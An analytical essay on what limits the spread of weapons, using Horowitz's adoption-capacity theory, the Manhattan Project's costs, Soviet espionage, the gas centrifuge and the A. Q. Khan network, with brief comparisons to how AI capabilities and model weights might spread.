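# How cost, infrastructure and secrecy decide who can field a weapon, and how AI compares

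## What limits the number of actors that can field a weapon

Some weapons stay with a few holders for decades, while others spread widely. More than eighty years after the first nuclear explosion, only nine states hold nuclear weapons, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that he knew of no armed group that had ever had one. By contrast, many states and armed groups have armed drones. Scholars of international relations call the spread of a weapon from its first holder to others "diffusion". They usually reserve "proliferation" for weapons whose spread other states try to stop, above all nuclear, chemical and biological ones. The new holder, or actor, may be a state, a company or an armed group.

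### Cost, infrastructure and two kinds of secrecy

Cost is the money an actor needs for each weapon and for everything required to get the first one working. Infrastructure is the plant, materials and trained organisation. It is the main obstacle to building nuclear weapons, because a bomb takes several kilograms of fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium), which is very hard to make even for someone who understands how a bomb works.

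The effect of secrecy is harder to predict, because it depends on what is hidden and from whom. Keeping designs and methods from others tends to lower the number of actors that can field a weapon. Concealing a whole programme from rivals and inspectors tends to raise it, since nobody can bomb, sanction or bargain away a programme they have not found. Closing a site to outsiders can have both effects, because it can keep the design from copyists and the evidence from inspectors.

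Even a leaked design may not be enough, because an actor also needs tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot get from documents. The political scientist Michael Horowitz gives an example in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010). When al-Qaeda began planning what became the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa, it had money, weapons and committed members. Osama bin Laden still sent some of his commanders to Hezbollah, a Lebanese Shia group whose theology he rejected, to learn how it had carried out the 1983 suicide bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut.

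### Adoption-capacity theory

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) is the fullest attempt to predict which weapons spread and how far. Its adoption-capacity theory covers major military innovations, by which Horowitz means a new way of fighting as well as the hardware. The theory follows an innovation's spread from what he calls the demonstration point, when a first user shows the world roughly what the innovation can do, as happened with the atomic bomb at Hiroshima. Every other state then has to respond by adopting the innovation, looking for a counter to it, allying with or against the first user, or staying neutral.

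Two requirements, financial intensity and organizational capital, shape that choice. Financial intensity is how much money adoption takes, per unit and in total. The price of each unit matters most, and an innovation with civilian uses needs less military money than a purely military one. Organizational capital is an organization's ability to change its recruiting, training and operations to suit the innovation. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* of his work, Horowitz assesses it by how broadly a military defines its task, how much it spends on experiments, and how long it has gone without a change of regime or a major lost war. He argues that militaries grow rigid when they go a long time without such disruption. He judges how much organizational capital an innovation demands by how much its first user had.

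An actor can adopt an innovation successfully if it has enough money and enough capacity to reorganise. The more an innovation requires of either, the more slowly it spreads and the fewer actors try to adopt it. Expensive innovations favour rich states, but innovations that disrupt an organisation often hinder those same states and give smaller, more adaptable actors an opening. The first user also keeps its lead for longer when the reorganisation is difficult.

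| Money needed | Reorganisation needed | Predicted spread | Horowitz's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Slowest, with very few adopters and a long lead for the first | Aircraft carriers |
| High | Low | Limited by wealth, to the benefit of existing powers | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Open to poor actors, but only to flexible ones | Suicide bombing |
| Low | Low | Fastest and widest, with a short lead for the first | None |

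His fourth case, the steel battleship, sits in the middle on both counts.

Nuclear weapons are rated as organisationally easy, despite the size of the industrial effort behind them, because organisational capital refers to the armed forces that will use the weapon. An air force can carry a bomb without reinventing itself, and even a crude bomb is enormously powerful. This approach counts the factories, engineers and fissile material as part of the price. That makes it hard to tell which part of the programme is the bottleneck, since a state with money may still be unable to buy the plant. The two requirements, money and organisational capital, also leave out concealment.

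The requirements for fielding a weapon also change over time. In passages from *The Diffusion of Military Power* quoted in a Strategic Studies Quarterly review, Horowitz argues that nuclear weapons become cheaper to acquire as information spreads and more scientists gain nuclear experience. He also argues that a state can spread payment for a nuclear programme over many years.

### The dispute over suicide terrorism

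Suicide bombing is the clearest test of the organisational half of the theory because it requires little money. Horowitz cites an estimate of $150 for a bomb, yet only 41 of the 233 terrorist groups in his sample adopted the tactic. Adoption is hard for an established group, which has trained its members to escape and resist interrogation. It must now recruit people to die, keep replacing them, and persuade commanders whose standing rests on other skills to accept the change. The Palestine Liberation Organization, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, all prominent before 1980, did not adopt suicide bombing in the years after Hezbollah's first attacks.

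Horowitz began with 823 groups recorded between 1968 and 2006 and kept those that had attacked more than once and killed at least one person. He then estimated how the probability of adoption varied with a group's "organizational age", defined as 2006 minus its founding year. In the simplest model, each extra year lowered the odds of adoption by about 6 percent, and the relationship held after he controlled for motive, region and links to al-Qaeda. For religiously motivated groups, the estimated probability was 50 to 60 percent in the first five years, 27 percent by year fifteen and 15 percent by year twenty-two. For other groups, it was at most 7.5 percent in the first five years, and the decline with age was too small to be statistically significant.

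Andrea and Mauro Gilli reanalysed the case in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that it does not support the theory. Horowitz replied in January 2015, and they answered him in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*. Their most damaging point is that subtracting the founding year from 2006 does not give a group's age. A group that formed in 1983 and collapsed within a year scores 23, although it never had time to grow a bureaucracy. The variable instead records how recently a group appeared, and 18 of the 41 adopters appeared after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those groups may have formed wanting to use suicide attacks, in which case their flexibility would not explain why they adopted them. Gilli and Gilli also argue that the management research behind the theory points to size at least as much as to age. When they tested size, larger groups were sometimes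 no less likely to adopt and sometimes more likely, whereas the theory implies they should be less likely.

Horowitz is quoted as replying that his measure was always meant to capture the time between a group's founding and the innovation's debut. His theory's core prediction is that groups founded before 1981 should adopt the innovation less often than groups founded later. He rejected size as a test of the theory and ran new models that accounted for when each group stopped operating.

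The defence weakens the theory, because if the dividing line is 1981, a group's age reflects how many suicide campaigns it could imitate as it developed, not how rigid it had become. In the original results, age also mattered only among religious groups, 69 of 75 of which were Islamic, yet bureaucracy ought to slow down a Marxist group just as much. Horowitz suggests that secular groups lacked the networks through which the tacit knowledge travelled. That may well be right, but then the networks explain much of the result. These problems don't refute the theory as a whole, and Gilli and Gilli accept that organisation limits the spread of military innovations in general, including drone warfare. But the suicide-bombing statistics are weak evidence for the theory, which has to rest on its naval and nuclear cases.

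### Opportunity and willingness

Gilli and Gilli also raised an objection that applies well beyond terrorism. Horowitz assumed that all groups under constant threat of extinction would be interested in a new and deadly tactic, so he treated every group that did not adopt it as unable to. This overlooks the difference between opportunity (being able to get a weapon) and willingness (wanting it). Gilli and Gilli measured willingness by the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army each group was fighting, reasoning that groups turn to suicide attacks when their enemy is too well protected for ordinary ones. When they included this measure, the variable for organizational capital was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level in seven of nine models. Horowitz countered that most suicide attacks strike stationary targets such as bases and police stations, and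 that the number of tanks is a poor guide to these. Gilli and Gilli conceded that their measure was imperfect but pointed out that nobody had offered a better one.

The distinction between ability and willingness is easier to see among states. Horowitz observes that many countries able to build nuclear weapons chose an alliance with the United States instead. A review in the Yale Review of International Studies cites South Korea, which dropped its nuclear programme after the United States extended its protection, and North Korea, which got the bomb with one of the poorest economies in the world. The reviewer writes that scholars who explain the spread of weapons by demand would argue from such cases that a state that really wants a weapon will obtain it. That claim is too strong, because a state may want a weapon and still be unable to produce the plutonium. But a determined government can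 clearly devote a far larger share of its income to the task than a contented one, and Horowitz's theory does not explain when a government will do so. The number of actors that hold a weapon includes only those both able and willing to acquire it, so it understates how many are able, sometimes by a wide margin. It could also change without any change in technology if an alliance broke down.

### From the number of holders to the chance of use

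A simple calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose each of *n* holders has a probability *p* of using the weapon in a given year, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that a single holder refrains is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and

P(at least one use) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p*, each holder's yearly chance of using the weapon, is 1 percent, the chance that at least one holder uses it in a given year is about 9 percent with nine holders and 39 percent with fifty. Over ten years, the figures are roughly 60 and 99 percent. The 1 percent is only an illustration. The true figure for nuclear states may well be lower, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although Bostrom notes that some scholars attribute this record partly to luck.

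The assumption that holders act independently is questionable. If their decisions tend to coincide, because one crisis draws in several of them, the chance of at least one use falls while the chance of several at once rises. If all fifty act together or not at all, the yearly chance of any use is back to 1 percent, but any use would be a war among all fifty. A more serious problem is that *p* depends on who else is armed. Fear of retaliation may lower it, fear that a rival will strike first may raise it, and one attack makes the next easier to imagine. Holders also differ from one another. If a tenth holder with a yearly chance of 20 percent joins the nine, the total rises from 9 to 27 percent, so who the next holder is can matter more than how many holders there are.

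Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment takes *n* to its limit. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and Bostrom asks what would have followed if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Cost and infrastructure would then have limited nobody, leaving only the secrecy of the know-how. If Szilard didn't tell his colleagues why they should stop publishing, few would listen, but if he did tell them, he would spread the secret. A government could not confiscate all the world's glass and metal. It might close the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out.

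Almost nobody wants to destroy a city, but if enough people could, some would try. If a billion people had the means and one in ten million of them tried in a given year, there would be a hundred attempts. Bostrom calls the people who would act this way even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He adds that a more destructive weapon could be catastrophic even if it were harder to make. If a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year of work, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could spend a year making a pathogen able to kill billions from a single release, a single success would be catastrophic.

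### Three things "AI" can mean

Commentators often place artificial intelligence towards the "easy nukes" end of this range, arguing that it consists of knowledge, which is hard to contain. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, examines whether highly general AI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into many more hands. The answer depends a good deal on what we assume an actor has.

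An actor might have the ability to train a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its day. Training requires compute, the calculation that specialised chips perform, so it takes money and physical infrastructure. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz applied his own theory to the narrow AI systems of the time and reasoned that high hardware costs would leave other countries to obtain advanced AI through trade, agreements or espionage.

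An actor might instead have only a copy of a model that someone else trained. A trained model consists of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable chips without repeating the training. Horowitz expected finished algorithms to spread as software does, much more easily than they could be created. Stealing weights spares the thief the costly step of training, whereas someone who steals a nuclear bomb design must still make the fissile material.

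Organizational capital matters again when a military fields a system built on a model. Horowitz expected systems that help commanders run a battle to require new specialities and new routes to promotion. He contrasted two American projects. Project Maven, which used algorithms to sort drone footage, threatened nobody's career and was fairly easy to introduce. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from an aircraft carrier and land on it without a pilot, worked well enough to fly but never went into production. Horowitz attributed this to bureaucratic resistance, and an air arm led by pilots had little reason to want the drone.

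## The first atomic bombs, 1942 to 1952

By early 1939, a good nuclear physicist could see how an atomic bomb might work. The German chemist Otto Hahn had discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, in December 1938 and published the result almost at once. If each split releases enough neutrons to cause more than one further split, a chain reaction follows and the energy released multiplies very quickly. Leo Szilard had been nearly alone with this idea since 1933. After the news of fission, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all reached it independently within about a week, as the philosopher Toby Ord recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). The United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all started bomb programmes during the Second World War, but only the American one produced a bomb before the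 war ended.

The main obstacle was getting the material. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope, or form of the element, that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which differs slightly in weight but is chemically identical, so no ordinary chemical process will separate the two. The physicist Niels Bohr said in 1939 that nobody could separate them without turning the United States into one huge factory.

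Early estimates show how much easier the physics was than the engineering. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only pounds of uranium-235, rather than the tons estimated earlier. The British government set up the MAUD committee to investigate, and the committee's July 1941 report predicted an explosive power within a factor of four of the Hiroshima bomb's. But it estimated that a plant able to make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than forty times that.

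### Oak Ridge and Hanford

The Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran from 1942, pursued two kinds of fissile material at once. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, it enriched uranium by raising the share of uranium-235. The largest plant, K-25, repeatedly pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers that let the lighter isotope through slightly more easily. A second plant, Y-12, used magnets to sort atoms by weight. This method was the easiest to get working, because laboratories already had small instruments of this kind, but it was also the most expensive for the amount of enrichment it achieved. Late in the war, the engineers realised that each method worked best at a different stage and linked the plants in series. They had already dropped the gas centrifuge, which later became far more efficient.

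The project made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State. In a reactor, a controlled chain reaction turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists can extract because it is a different element. By Ord's figures, the American plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes of natural uranium, and its reactors needed some 2,000 tonnes of unusually pure graphite to slow the neutrons down. The extraction plant was so radioactive that operators had to run it remotely, using early closed-circuit television. Even so, Ord estimates that the uranium route cost about three times as much, and it yielded fewer bombs.

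The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), separates what the government spent on building each site from what it spent on running it, up to the end of 1945:

| Site | Purpose | Construction | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion | $458 million | $54 million |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium with magnets | $301 million | $177 million |
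| Hanford | Producing plutonium | $340 million | $50 million |
| Los Alamos | Designing and assembling the bombs | $37 million | $37 million |

Oak Ridge also used a great deal of electricity. Wellerstein, using records that Cameron Reed found, estimates that it took about 0.9 percent of all the power generated in the United States, not the seventh that is often claimed. Oak Ridge also needed far more operating staff than Hanford, where the chain reaction itself made the plutonium.

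### Money, people and land

The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion to the end of 1945. Wellerstein converts that to about $30 billion in 2012 dollars, or somewhat over $40 billion after general inflation since then. Oak Ridge and Hanford together accounted for a little over 80 percent of the cost, and Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs, for 4 percent. The government therefore spent about $21 at the two sites that made the fissile material for every dollar it spent on design.

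Employment followed the same pattern. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), Wellerstein uses a once-secret personnel report to put the peak at 125,310 contractor employees in June 1944. At most a few thousand of them were at Los Alamos. Conditions were poor and many workers left. Average turnover among Hanford's construction workers reached 20 percent a month. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by the end of the war.

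Despite its size, the project did not strain the American economy. At its peak in 1944, it took about 0.4 percent of national income, and Ord calculates that its total cost equalled nine days of American war spending. A country with a smaller economy could have raised the money over a longer period, but it would have had more trouble finding the engineers, the construction firms and the legal power to clear whole districts. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, the government took the land for its three main sites under a wartime law, displacing farmers and Native American tribes, some of whom had thirty days to leave.

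Most of the cost also came before the first bomb. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* divides the spending up to August 1945 by the four bombs produced, which gives an average of $5 billion each in 1996 dollars, or about $440 million at the time. Ord estimates that once the plants were built, running them cost only about $97 million for each further uranium bomb. In Horowitz's theory, the price per unit matters most, and for nuclear weapons that price depends heavily on whether an actor already has the plants.

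The 4 percent of the budget that went to Los Alamos understates how hard the bomb was to design, because scientists' salaries were small. Ord cites an estimate that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists took part, many of them refugees whom Hitler had driven out of Europe. No country could have trained many more in six years, however much it spent.

### Szilard's campaign against publication

Because the idea of the bomb was so easy to think of, Szilard tried to keep the supporting evidence out of print. He had secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Navy. *New report* (2015), from the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises a study of his efforts by the researcher Katja Grace. She found it unclear whether he meant the patent to hide the idea or to draw the military's attention to it, and concluded that it did neither.

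After the discovery of fission, Szilard asked other physicists to hold back their results. Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused. In April 1939 the team published a measurement showing that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Within about a week, German officials had held a secret meeting on fission and started a project in the war office. Grace concluded that the paper led several powers to begin weapons programmes. Scientists resisted secrecy partly because they wanted credit for their discoveries. Bohr also objected on principle, because he thought open science could help nations rise above their disputes.

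Szilard had more success in the United States. He persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite would work in a reactor, and he stopped another physicist from publishing the idea of a plutonium bomb. German scientists then measured graphite wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and committed to heavy water, which was scarce. Szilard may not deserve the credit for this, because Soviet physicists published a correct value for graphite in a leading American journal in 1940, and Ord reports that the countries that could have used it seem not to have noticed. Grace judges that Szilard probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may have mattered little because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

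In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that the names of prominent American physicists and chemists had begun to disappear from the journals, and concluded from this that the United States must be working on a bomb.

### Secrecy inside the project and the race with Germany

Once the army took over, it divided the work so that few people could see the whole. *The insane costs of the first atomic bombs*, a popular account from We Are The Mighty, describes how managers split the key components among new sites, existing factories and subcontractors, so that many workers did not know what they were making. This raised the project's cost and complexity but helped keep it secret. It worked best on the huge workforce at the plants and much less well at Los Alamos, where the parts of the design came together and at least three Soviet sources worked.

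German secrecy fed the fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, which was a key motive for both the American and the British programmes. But Germany had decided against an industrial programme in 1942, the year the United States committed itself to one. German physicists continued small reactor experiments but did not try an efficient arrangement of the uranium until February 1945, weeks before Allied troops overran them. Wellerstein argues that whether they fully understood the physics is secondary, because they never came close to building the factories a bomb required.

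Secrecy hid the German project's lack of progress from the Allies, who could have tried harder to discover it. They repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water, but Ord finds that they did surprisingly little spying on the German programme itself until after the Normandy landings, when American teams raced ahead of the troops to look for it. By then the United States had spent most of the money for its own project. Better intelligence might not have stopped that project, since the United States was also at war with Japan, but it would have removed the main reason for hurry.

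### How the Soviet Union caught up

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. Its spies had supplied excellent information about the Manhattan Project. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of the MAUD report at about the time American scientists first learned what it contained. In March 1943 Soviet scientists learned from espionage that reactors could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium for a bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, handed over a description and diagram of the plutonium bomb before anyone had tested it. One Soviet estimate put the material from espionage at 10,000 typewritten pages in total.

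Historians often estimate that all this saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Richard Rhodes, whose histories Ord relies on heavily, favours two, mainly because Soviet scientists would otherwise not have learned about plutonium until August 1945. Nobody can measure the time saved directly, so these estimates depend on guessing how quickly the scientists would have found the same things themselves.

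The United States then published much of what it had learned. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected his scientists to disperse after the war and talk, so he commissioned an official account to define what they could and could not discuss. The government released the account, known as the Smyth Report, on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It outlined uranium enrichment, reactors and plutonium. Wellerstein explains that the report emphasized physics because physicists around the world already knew much of that physics, and that it left out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering of the plants.

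The Smyth Report gave the Soviet Union little information that its spies had not already supplied, and Ord thinks its main use was to confirm intelligence of uncertain reliability. The first printing mentioned a problem in running reactors that the censors had meant to conceal, and they removed the sentence from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and realised from the deletion that the problem was important.

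Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb could be built within a few years, which was more valuable information than either source provided. Before August 1945, a government considering a bomb risked spending a fortune on something that might prove impossible or take decades. Stalin responded to the bombing by immediately expanding his programme.

The spying did not supply any plutonium. Wellerstein has seen estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the Soviet bomb, slightly more than on the American one. Uranium was also short, because by the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore. According to Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, uranium captured in Germany brought forward the first plutonium reactor by about a year. If he was right, the captured uranium saved as much time as the lower estimate for all the spying.

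### MacKenzie and Spinardi on what a blueprint leaves out

Even with a diagram of a working bomb, the Soviet Union needed more than plutonium to build its own, according to the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argue that designing a bomb depends on tacit knowledge. They conclude that if the designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and a later generation would have to develop them again.

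Their evidence, which also appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), begins at Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because, he said, building a bomb would be easy once the material was available. Oppenheimer thought in 1942 that three experienced men and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems, and the first plans for the laboratory provided for about forty scientists and assistants. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of around 3,000. Much of the extra work was engineering that nobody had foreseen. For instance, the reactors' plutonium proved unsuitable for the simple design the scientists had planned, so they had to develop a much harder one, implosion, in which explosives compress the plutonium from all sides.

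The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy that implosion bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, asked for 70 people and had to explain why he needed so many. In the end he needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not greatly reduced the experimental work, because his team still had to repeat the calculations and tests. The stolen design and the Smyth Report did give the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had.

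Britain took five years to build its own bomb, from 1947 to its first test in October 1952, whereas the American original had taken three. It was slower even though more than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles, and had written a working manual for the bomb from memory after an American law ended the collaboration in 1946. These veterans could list the parts of the bomb but often did not know how to make them, and they had to work out for themselves how to handle molten plutonium and cast explosives to an exact shape. Planners in 1944 had envisaged an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon. The team also changed the design, partly for safety, so the bomb it tested was no longer a copy.

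MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge a serious weakness in these histories as evidence about skill. Both countries had to produce their fissile material while designing the bomb, so the length of each programme doesn't show how long the design alone would have taken. Britain also had less to spend on producing the material, and other parts of its government were reluctant to release skilled staff.

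The United States founded the Livermore laboratory in California in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos. Livermore could draw on the national stock of fissile material and read the Los Alamos files, yet its first two bombs, in 1953, failed badly, and it had no successful test until March 1955. Because it had deliberately chosen an untried design instead of copying Los Alamos, its failures show that new designs are difficult even for people with every document, but not that a copy would have failed.

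There is also strong evidence against the larger claim. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, the first test of every national programme after the American one succeeded, including those of France in 1960 and China in 1964, neither of which had extensive help from people who had already designed a working bomb. If the missing skill were very hard to recreate, at least one of these tests should have failed. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes further evidence against it, an American experiment in the 1960s in which the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information alone. However, a paper design leaves out manufacturing, where the British had most of their trouble.

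The need for tacit knowledge seems to have slowed each new programme and required a large staff, but it doesn't seem to have stopped any that had the material and kept going. That record leaves out the German and Japanese programmes, which never obtained enough material to find out whether they could design a bomb.

### The length of the lead

Ord infers from the Soviet success that even an artificial intelligence developer with security as tight as that of Los Alamos should expect its key ideas to reach rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough. The leader would then have almost no time to make its system safe before rivals caught up, so he concludes that work on safety has to proceed alongside work on more capable systems. He acknowledges the main objection, that only the Soviet Union spied this well and that it had unusual advantages, including an established network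 of agents and many Western sympathisers who wanted no payment. He still expects spying to remain effective, and suspects that secrets will be harder to keep in a company in peacetime than in an army laboratory at war.

The dates support Ord's claim that ideas leak quickly, but give weaker support to the claim that a leak brings a rival close to having the weapon. Soviet scientists knew about the plutonium route in 1943 and had a detailed description of the bomb in 1945, but could not test one until 1949. For those last four years, the American lead rested mainly on reactors, uranium and manufacturing skill, which the Soviet Union had to acquire for itself. How far Ord's warning applies to another technology depends on how much a rival still has to build after it has the idea.

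## The gas centrifuge and the nine nuclear states

In 1945 a state that understood the bomb still had to build something like Oak Ridge or Hanford to get one. The gas centrifuge, which the Manhattan Project tried and dropped, has since made uranium enrichment plants far smaller and cheaper. Yet by most counts nine states had nuclear weapons around 1990, and nine have them now. If the plant were the only obstacle, that number should have climbed steeply once the centrifuge worked.

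### Why a centrifuge plant is small and hard to find

In a gaseous-diffusion plant such as K-25, each pass through a barrier enriches the uranium gas only slightly, so the plant has to repeat the step a huge number of times, with large compressors driving the gas at every stage. A centrifuge spins the gas in a tube, so that the heavier isotope tends to collect near the wall. It separates far more in one step, so a centrifuge plant takes up less room and uses much less power. In Physics Today (2008), Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Scott Kemp put a centrifuge plant's typical power consumption at about 160 watts per square metre of floor, roughly that of a catering business, compared with 10,000 for a diffusion plant.

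The low power use makes the plant hard to find. An infrared camera cannot pick it out by its heat, and from outside it looks like any other industrial building. Very little gas leaks out, and nobody can detect it from more than a few kilometres away. Inspectors can therefore test for gas at a site they already suspect, but cannot search a whole country this way. The Federation of American Scientists adds in *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* that such a plant is easier to put underground or harden against attack.

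Declared centrifuge plants are a problem too. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, has no power to stop a state from making a bomb. Its inspections are meant to uncover cheating early enough for other governments to act, but a plant that makes reactor fuel can switch to weapons material within days. Wood, Glaser and Kemp calculate that a plant sized to fuel one commercial reactor could supply material for dozens of bombs a year.

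A state with reactors also has a legitimate reason to own an enrichment plant. Buying enriched uranium abroad is usually cheaper, but even if enriching it at home cost three times the market price, the cost of nuclear electricity would rise by less than 10 percent. A government can reasonably justify that increase as insurance against losing its foreign supply.

### How the know-how got out

The United States saw the danger of the gas centrifuge early but acted too late. According to the National Security Archive's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, Washington ruled in 1954 against a Brazilian attempt to buy centrifuges from West Germany. The best work was then under way in the Soviet Union, where Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, helped make the machine run reliably. After the Soviet authorities released him in 1956, American intelligence agents intercepted him, and he eventually agreed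 to repeat his work at the University of Virginia. His work there led to a new generation of centrifuges in the United States and in Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, three countries that later pooled their efforts in a company called Urenco.

In 1960 the United States tried to classify gas centrifuge technology. Wellerstein points out in *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012) that non-Americans working abroad had produced all the key developments. Classification therefore meant that nobody in the United States could work on centrifuges without a security clearance, while scientists in Europe carried on more freely. Szilard had the same problem in 1939, when he persuaded Fermi to withhold fission results but could not persuade Joliot-Curie.

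### Kemp's study of twenty countries

Kemp (2014) concludes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could develop the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled parts. He drew on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, once-secret studies by the American and British governments, and interviews with the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He told MIT News in *3 Questions* that technology had once been a barrier, but that the barrier slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing surpassed what the machine requires.

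The former British ambassador Peter Jenkins, summarising the study in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that thirteen of the twenty states that built enrichment plants did so without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. The two figures may not cover quite the same thing, but by either count most of the programmes had little or no outside help.

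Kemp compares a small centrifuge plant with K-25 in a passage from the study that Milan quotes in his blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*. At its wartime peak, K-25 employed some 12,000 people under a forty-four-acre roof, and by 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and Kemp suggests it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

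The $20 million figure is the low end of a range and covers only the enrichment plant. A state would also have to find and process the uranium, design and make the weapon, and have some means of delivering it. K-25 also produced far more than a plant for one bomb a year would, so comparing $20 million with K-25's construction cost, about $7 billion in 2012 dollars, exaggerates the fall in price. Even so, almost any government could raise $20 million.

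Kemp says one difficulty remains, which is knowing how to run a research and development programme. Libya failed at this and Iraq may have too, and he attributes their trouble to political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions. Horowitz's measure of organisational difficulty covers the armed forces but not laboratories, which in Libya seem to have mattered more than the air force or the money.

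The main objection to Kemp is about which states succeeded alone. Italy and Sweden are on his list of countries that developed the centrifuge independently, but neither went on to build a bomb. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on illicit trade, argues that the states that caused most concern, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea, could not make centrifuges themselves and turned to foreign suppliers. The Federation of American Scientists likewise holds that the machines require materials, parts and precision tools unusual enough for governments to monitor the trade in them, much as some governments now restrict the sale of AI chips. Italy's success may therefore be weak evidence of what Libya could do.

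Kemp would answer that even the early programmes used few people and simple tools, and that many or most developing countries could now match them. That is plausible but an extrapolation, since a state that buys parts has not shown that it could have managed without them. He would still keep controls, which make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges, restrict other routes to the bomb, and force a state to spend time solving problems that a supplier would have solved for it.

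### What A. Q. Khan sold

Pakistan decided to develop nuclear weapons in about 1972, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, and India's nuclear test of 1974 made the effort more urgent. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist then working for Urenco in the Netherlands, copied blueprints of its centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan and used the designs and his contacts among European suppliers to build the plant that enriched the uranium for Pakistan's first bomb. Of the nine nuclear states, only Pakistan made the material for its first bomb with centrifuges.

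Khan then began selling outdated Pakistani parts and blueprints on the black market. Iraq turned him down because it feared a sting. Iran and Libya bought from him, and reports in 2002 suggested that North Korea had also been in contact with him.

The buyers did not get what Khan had. Libya never produced a working plant and gave up its equipment after Britain and the United States persuaded Muammar Gaddafi to dismantle the programme. Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987 and tested its first complete cascade, made up of 164 linked centrifuges, in April 2006. Iran suspended enrichment for diplomatic reasons in late 2003, which accounts for part of the nineteen-year delay, but most of the delay came before that.

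Iraq, which refused Khan's package, did better at first. It started a centrifuge programme in 1987, floundered, and then hired several disaffected German engineers. With their help it built and tested a modified version of an old Urenco design within four years of starting, just before the 1991 Gulf War. The contrast with Libya fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge, but these are only a handful of cases, and the countries differed in many ways besides whom they hired.

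In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig tested statistically whether foreign help makes states more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He distinguished ordinary help with nuclear power from sensitive assistance, which is help with weapon design, weapons-grade material or plants to make it. States that received sensitive assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than similar states that did not. Kroenig explains that recipients can skip early design problems, learn from experienced people, spend less and attract less attention.

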